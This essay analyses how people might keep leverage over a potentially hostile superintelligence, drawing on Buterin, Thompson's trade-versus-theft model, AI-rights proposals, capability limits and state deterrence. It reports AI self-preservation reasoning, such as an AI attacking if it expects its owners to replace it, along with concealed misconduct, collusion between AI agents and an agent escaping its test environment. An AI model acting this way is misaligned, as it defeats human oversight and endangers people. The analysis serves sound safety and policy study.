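Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks that stories of AI takeover give all the new technology to one side. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) examines a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published that April. In the scenario's darker ending, an AI covers much of the planet with factories and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin asks why people in such a world would still defend themselves with the tools of 2025.

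He estimates that better air filtering could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences by half as much again as they would otherwise achieve. Together they would reduce transmission by a factor of

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A person with measles infects about 15 others when nobody is immune. If the three protections together cut transmission by a factor of 18, that number would fall to about 0.8, so each group of patients would infect a smaller group and the outbreak would die out. This assumes that nearly everybody has all three protections and that each works as well alongside the others as it does alone. An AI planning an attack would also know about the protections.

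Buterin expects defenders to win eventually in computer security, because programmers with tools as good as the attackers' can find the flaws in their code before releasing it. He admits that most experts are less optimistic. In 2026, AI found flaws much faster than people repaired them, which shows that having the same tools isn't enough if repairs take longer. Buterin's argument would apply better once AI could also write, test and install the repairs.

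He wants people to have their own AI to help them resist manipulation by a superhuman AI, even if theirs is slightly weaker. Protecting only the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions might be enough.

All this depends on three conditions: local authorities outside the hostile AI's control run physical security, the AI can't disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and it doesn't control so much of what people read and hear that nobody bothers with defence. Karnofsky's assumption that the AIs people use for help would join the attack contradicts the first condition and probably the second. The disagreement is therefore largely about whose side the defenders' AIs would take, which also determines how much leverage people could get from rival systems.

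Buterin argues that a good chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already had a powerful position. Suppose the AI values complete control at 100, its present position at 90 and a failed attack at 0. If its chance of success is p, attacking is worth 100p on average, so it should attack only if p is above 90%. But if it expects its owners to replace it next month, its present position might be worth only 5, and it should attack if p is above 5%. Defences that kept p between 5% and 90% would therefore deter it only in the first case.

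*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences that can stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also protect people from an AI that faithfully obeyed a criminal or a hostile government. Methods for making AI obedient would not provide that protection.

### Noticing in time

People can't use this leverage until they know something is wrong. Cotra suggests watching for AI systems that take steps towards self-sufficiency, because an AI trying to take over would need to do so. Such steps could be hard to recognize, since companies also install robots for ordinary business reasons.

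Suppose an AI acted against its owners' wishes for two months before anyone noticed. If it worked ten times as fast as a person, it could do twenty months of one person's work in that time. A very damaging action would probably attract attention sooner, but a capable AI might conceal it.

The source of even an obvious attack may be unclear. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. Identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need. The players learned only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack, and even then nobody knew the agents' goals. Before that, a government might have retaliated against a rival country whose help it needed.

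Even once people recognize the threat, they still have to act together. If governments that controlled half of the world's AI computing power switched it off, an AI that had spread everywhere would keep the other half. The countries that acted would lose the use of their own systems and fall behind those that refused. Each government would therefore have a reason to wait for the others, and the AI could use that time to become less dependent on all of them.

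## Human leverage through trade, rival AIs and decisions made in advance

People might have some leverage over an AI even if they had no weapon against it and no government could switch it off. People produce less when somebody robs them, so an AI that wanted a steady supply of what they make might gain more by trading with them, or at least by leaving them something, than by seizing everything they had.

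### When restraint pays better than theft

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, works out when this would happen. The superintelligence in the model wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can buy or steal it. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

At first, governments can still punish the AI, for instance by fining it or capping its electricity. If the threat is credible, the AI buys zinc instead of stealing it. But a threat isn't credible when punishing a theft would hurt people more than the theft did, so the AI could get away with small thefts.

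Thompson next makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals, each of which controls its own area. People can now respond to theft by moving part of their zinc production to a rival's area. Let S be what the AI gains by stealing everything once, s the smaller amount it can get in each later period after people have left, and T what it gets in each period if it takes little enough that they stay. Later gains count for less, so the AI multiplies each period's gain by a further factor of δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a more patient AI. Restraint is worth T ÷ (1 − δ) in total, and theft is worth S + δs ÷ (1 − δ). Restraint is therefore at least as good if

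δ ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s).

Suppose an AI can either gain 40 per period by trading with humans (T), or gain 100 once by stealing from them (S) and 20 in each later period (s). Restraint is worth at least as much as theft only if the AI's discount factor (δ), the weight it gives a payoff one period later, is at least 0.75. If δ is 0.9, restraint is worth 400 and theft 280, but if δ is 0.5, restraint is worth 80 and theft 120.

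If the AI has no rivals, people have nowhere else to go, but the same formula applies and s is still small, because people who expect to lose everything have little reason to produce much. A patient AI would tax their output and leave them enough to keep working. This follows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a bandit who settles down to rule a place takes less than one who is passing through. The AI might commit to a fixed tax rate so that people would invest more. Thompson accepts that the same logic describes a slave owner who provides food and education only to the extent that doing so raises output.

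In the bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything and no interest in what people make later. Anyone who produced a surplus would lose it, so people produce only enough to live on. The AI can then get a large amount of zinc only by paying for it in advance. Let E be what the AI gains from the deal, I what it would gain by ignoring people and doing something else, and β how much it values a gain that arrives after the delay, compared with one today. It pays if

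β × E ≥ I.

If E is 50 and I is 40, β must be at least 0.8. A less patient AI would leave people alone at subsistence. Each person already has a reason not to produce a surplus, so nobody has to organise a strike.

But in this case the AI in the model can only trade with people, steal from them or ignore them. An AI strong enough to take all the zinc could presumably also threaten anyone who refused to mine it, as the slave owners of Saint-Domingue threatened people who refused to work.

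Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. On this view, it could be a mistake to design AI to care only about the near future, which some researchers have proposed as a way to make it accept being switched off. If such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have more reason to steal than a patient one.

But an AI that expects to live a long time may still be impatient. If it could use stolen resources to build factories that doubled its wealth every year, a tonne of zinc now would be worth two tonnes next year, and the AI would act as if δ were 0.5. In the example above, stealing is the better choice whenever the AI can make its resources grow by more than a third in each period. An AI that expected a rival to overtake it would also be impatient.

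Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But Thompson assumes throughout that human output is worth having. If machines could make the same zinc more cheaply on the same land, even a patient AI would have no reason to leave the land to people.

### What people would have to sell

Thompson defends the assumption with the economic idea of comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, illustrate it with the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and can do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer is better at both jobs, but doing her own taxes would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring the accountant.

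A superintelligence could be in the lawyer's position. Suppose that an hour on its chips can produce either 1,000 units of research or ten repairs to its computers by robots. Each repair then means giving up 100 units of research. The AI gains by hiring a person who can do only one repair an hour, as long as it gives up less than 100 units per repair to do so. Greater intelligence alone doesn't end trade. If the AI became ten times better at research and no better at repairs, each repair it did itself would mean giving up 1,000 units, so it could offer the person even more.

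The theory compares trading with living apart. It doesn't consider whether one side would do better still by taking the other's land.

 

Machines displaced working animals in this way. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, and tractors were still better used for heavier work, but a horse's labour was no longer worth the land needed to grow its feed.

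People need land and energy too. Humanity uses 20 terawatts, about 2.5 kilowatts per person, which is enough to run three of the H100 chips described earlier. The world also has roughly 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. At a cautious average of 5 watts per square metre, solar panels on that land would supply 10 kilowatts, enough for another 14 chips. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, each chip has the raw computing power of one brain. An AI with suitable software, and robots for physical work, could therefore get far more out of one person's share of these resources than that person could offer in return.

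Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem. If the AI is short of chips, it can hire people without giving any up, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it has an incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The first case is better for humans but may not last, because the AI would want to build more chip factories, which need land and energy.

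Even while trade continues, people might gain little from it. Econlib points out that comparative advantage explains why both sides benefit, but not how they divide the benefit. The lawyer would pay up to $500, but if a hundred accountants wanted the job, they might bid the price down to the least that any of them could live on.

An AI that needed nothing from people might still harm them by accident, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests people could offer it something in exchange for stopping, but it would have to be something the AI wanted and couldn't just take. People would be safer if the AI cared about them even slightly. They use only about one six-thousandth as much energy as the planet absorbs from sunlight, so a very powerful AI would give up little by leaving them alone. An AI with no concern for them would have no reason to give up even that much.

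### Trading with ants

In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Grace (2023) argues that humans don't trade with ants because nobody can explain an offer to them. People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often cite ants as a comparison. Grace points out that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes or finding leaks inside walls. She estimates that a million ants would work for about $5 of sugar a day and could clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria, probably for less than a human cleaner would charge. It would also be worth giving ants a plate of honey to leave a house on request.

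An AI could talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't apply. But Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. Ants are valuable in her examples because they are tiny, they eat little, and nobody can yet build a robot to match them. People would need a similar advantage over the machines a superintelligence could build.

Beekeeping is closer to Thompson's tax. Beekeepers take some of the honey and leave or replace enough for the colony to survive the winter. The bees never agreed to this, and they are safe only while somebody wants honey or pollination.

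### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein want to make trade attractive before AI is strong enough to take everything. Under present law, a company owns its AI and can switch it off or retrain it if the AI's goals differ from its own. An AI with different goals therefore has a reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model these incentives with illustrative payoffs.

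| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. A promise not to attack would not help, because no court could enforce it after one side had destroyed the other.

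Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then trade a vaccine formula for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. If each trade is worth 3 points to each side, 1,667 trades would earn the AI 5,001 points, slightly more than it would gain from a successful attack. Property would also give the AI something to lose, so fines could deter it.

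They leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That isn't always enough. If there were a 0.1% chance after each trade that the relationship would end, the expected total would be

3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000,

which is less than 5,000 however long the trading might last. The chance would have to be below 0.06% for peace to pay better. Rights also leave the danger of mutual fear in place. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since 1,000 is more than 0.

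Salib and Goldstein argue that trade discourages violence, and cite evidence that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. But trade doesn't always prevent war. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

Legal rights also depend on someone enforcing them. The Cherokee had traded with European settlers for generations, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. But settlers wanted the land, and in 1838 soldiers forced the Cherokee west. Thousands died on the journey. A superintelligence that controlled the police would face no more pressure to obey a court than Georgia did.

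The proposal therefore makes most sense for AIs that are powerful enough to be dangerous but not powerful enough to ignore the law. Salib and Goldstein would deny these AIs the right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, because a sudden change in power could make an attack worthwhile again.

### Whether rival AIs would protect people

Several superintelligences might protect people by competing for them, as in Thompson's model, or by stopping one another from seizing everything. But they might instead agree to share the gains, which would leave people with no rival AI to turn to.

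Suppose that n equally strong AIs agree to take heavily from everyone and split the total, M, equally. One of them could break the agreement by taking slightly less, attract nearly everybody, and keep almost all of M for one period. If the others then competed so hard that nobody gained anything afterwards, keeping the agreement would be better as long as

(M ÷ n) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ M, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two AIs could hold to the agreement with a δ of 0.5, while ten would need 0.9, so collusion gets harder with more rivals, especially if they can't see what the others are doing. The patience that would make a single AI restrain itself would also make it easier for several AIs to collude.

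Some weak countries between strong rivals have kept their independence, and others have lost it. Siam, now Thailand, lost territory to Britain and France but stayed independent, partly because each empire preferred a buffer to a border with the other. Russia, Prussia and Austria were also rivals, but they divided all of Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

AIs might cooperate more easily than empires. Copies of one model are likely to have the same goals, and Salib and Goldstein warn that easy coordination among copies could remove the incentives their proposal depends on. The agent on GitHub that set up a second agent to vouch for it was a small example of such coordination. AIs from different companies may have less in common, and people could reward one for reporting another's plans. The reward is most valuable while people still control the chips and electricity that the informer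 wants.

### Losing leverage without a contest

People could also lose their leverage without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, companies and states have a reason to use it and less reason to care what people want.

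The changes can reinforce one another. A company that replaces its workers has more money to lobby the government, and a government that collects most of its taxes from automated companies has more reason to listen to them. This can happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI involved does exactly what its owner asked.

Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Some of their governments need little tax from their citizens and give them little say. But Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, because it already had strong institutions. People who no longer worked could similarly keep their votes and own shares in the automated companies. These rights would have to survive for decades after people could no longer defend them by striking.

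In November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued about whether people should ever give up control on purpose. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the New York Times that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" and warned that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. A week later, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. Dario Amodei told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car.

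The distinction is clear for a car but less so for larger tasks. An AI that set interest rates or divided up a national health budget would be both completing a task and governing. If its decisions would save lives, there is a serious case for letting it make them, but it matters whether people could take back control. They might keep the legal right to overrule the AI but lose the skill to tell when they should, like a chess player who can only make a strong program's moves worse by changing them.

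### Limits on capability

Some forms of leverage exist only before anyone builds a superintelligence. People can decide how capable to make an AI, but they can't count on being able to change that decision once the AI can resist them.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Under the proposal, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose a level for it, or say who would check compliance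 and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, following Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. If it gave probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on to the n words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n).

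Suppose a model gave the four words of a short sentence probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ¼. Multiplying the inverses, 2, 4, 8 and 4, gives 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. This is the model's perplexity: on average, it was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

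Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a modern AI's intelligence comes from training it to predict a huge amount of text, so perplexity tracks the source of many abilities. Perplexity has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become too easy.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes the company's own figures. But Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The proposed measure leaves out this later stage of training, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

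A limit on loss alone can miss large differences in capability between AI models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Companies could also look for better training methods while a limit is in place, then advance quickly once it is raised.

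Perplexity is also an awkward way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than humans, although they were far worse than humans at most other things. A limit on how far AI may exceed human ability would need some other test of human ability.

Amodei has also proposed limiting the speed of progress. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles for legislation, which include outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Evaluators with this access could notice a jump in ability that didn't show up in perplexity. But every such limit has to cover companies that would rather not join. OpenAI says that pausing work on its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped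 from its test environment, came "at a real competitive cost".

### Deterrence between states

States could try to enforce limits on one another by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one state sought AI dominance, its rivals could disrupt the project with cyberattacks or, if those failed, bomb the data centres. In their account, this threat would deter states from trying. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers won't attack each other because neither would survive the retaliation.

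The comparison is imperfect. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everybody can see, while sabotage has to come before the superintelligence is finished, and nobody knows exactly when that will be. The prize is also enormous. Suppose that a state values success at 100 and would lose 20 if its rivals sabotaged the project. If the chance of sabotage is q, the project is worth

100 × (1 − q) − 20 × q,

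which is positive unless q is above 83%. If the state valued success at 1,000, its rivals would need a 98% chance of stopping it.

Finding the project may also get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates which imply that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three to six each year. At that rate, work that now requires a one-gigawatt data centre would need a hundredth as much computing in about two and a half to four years, and the site could be small enough to hide among thousands of ordinary data centres.
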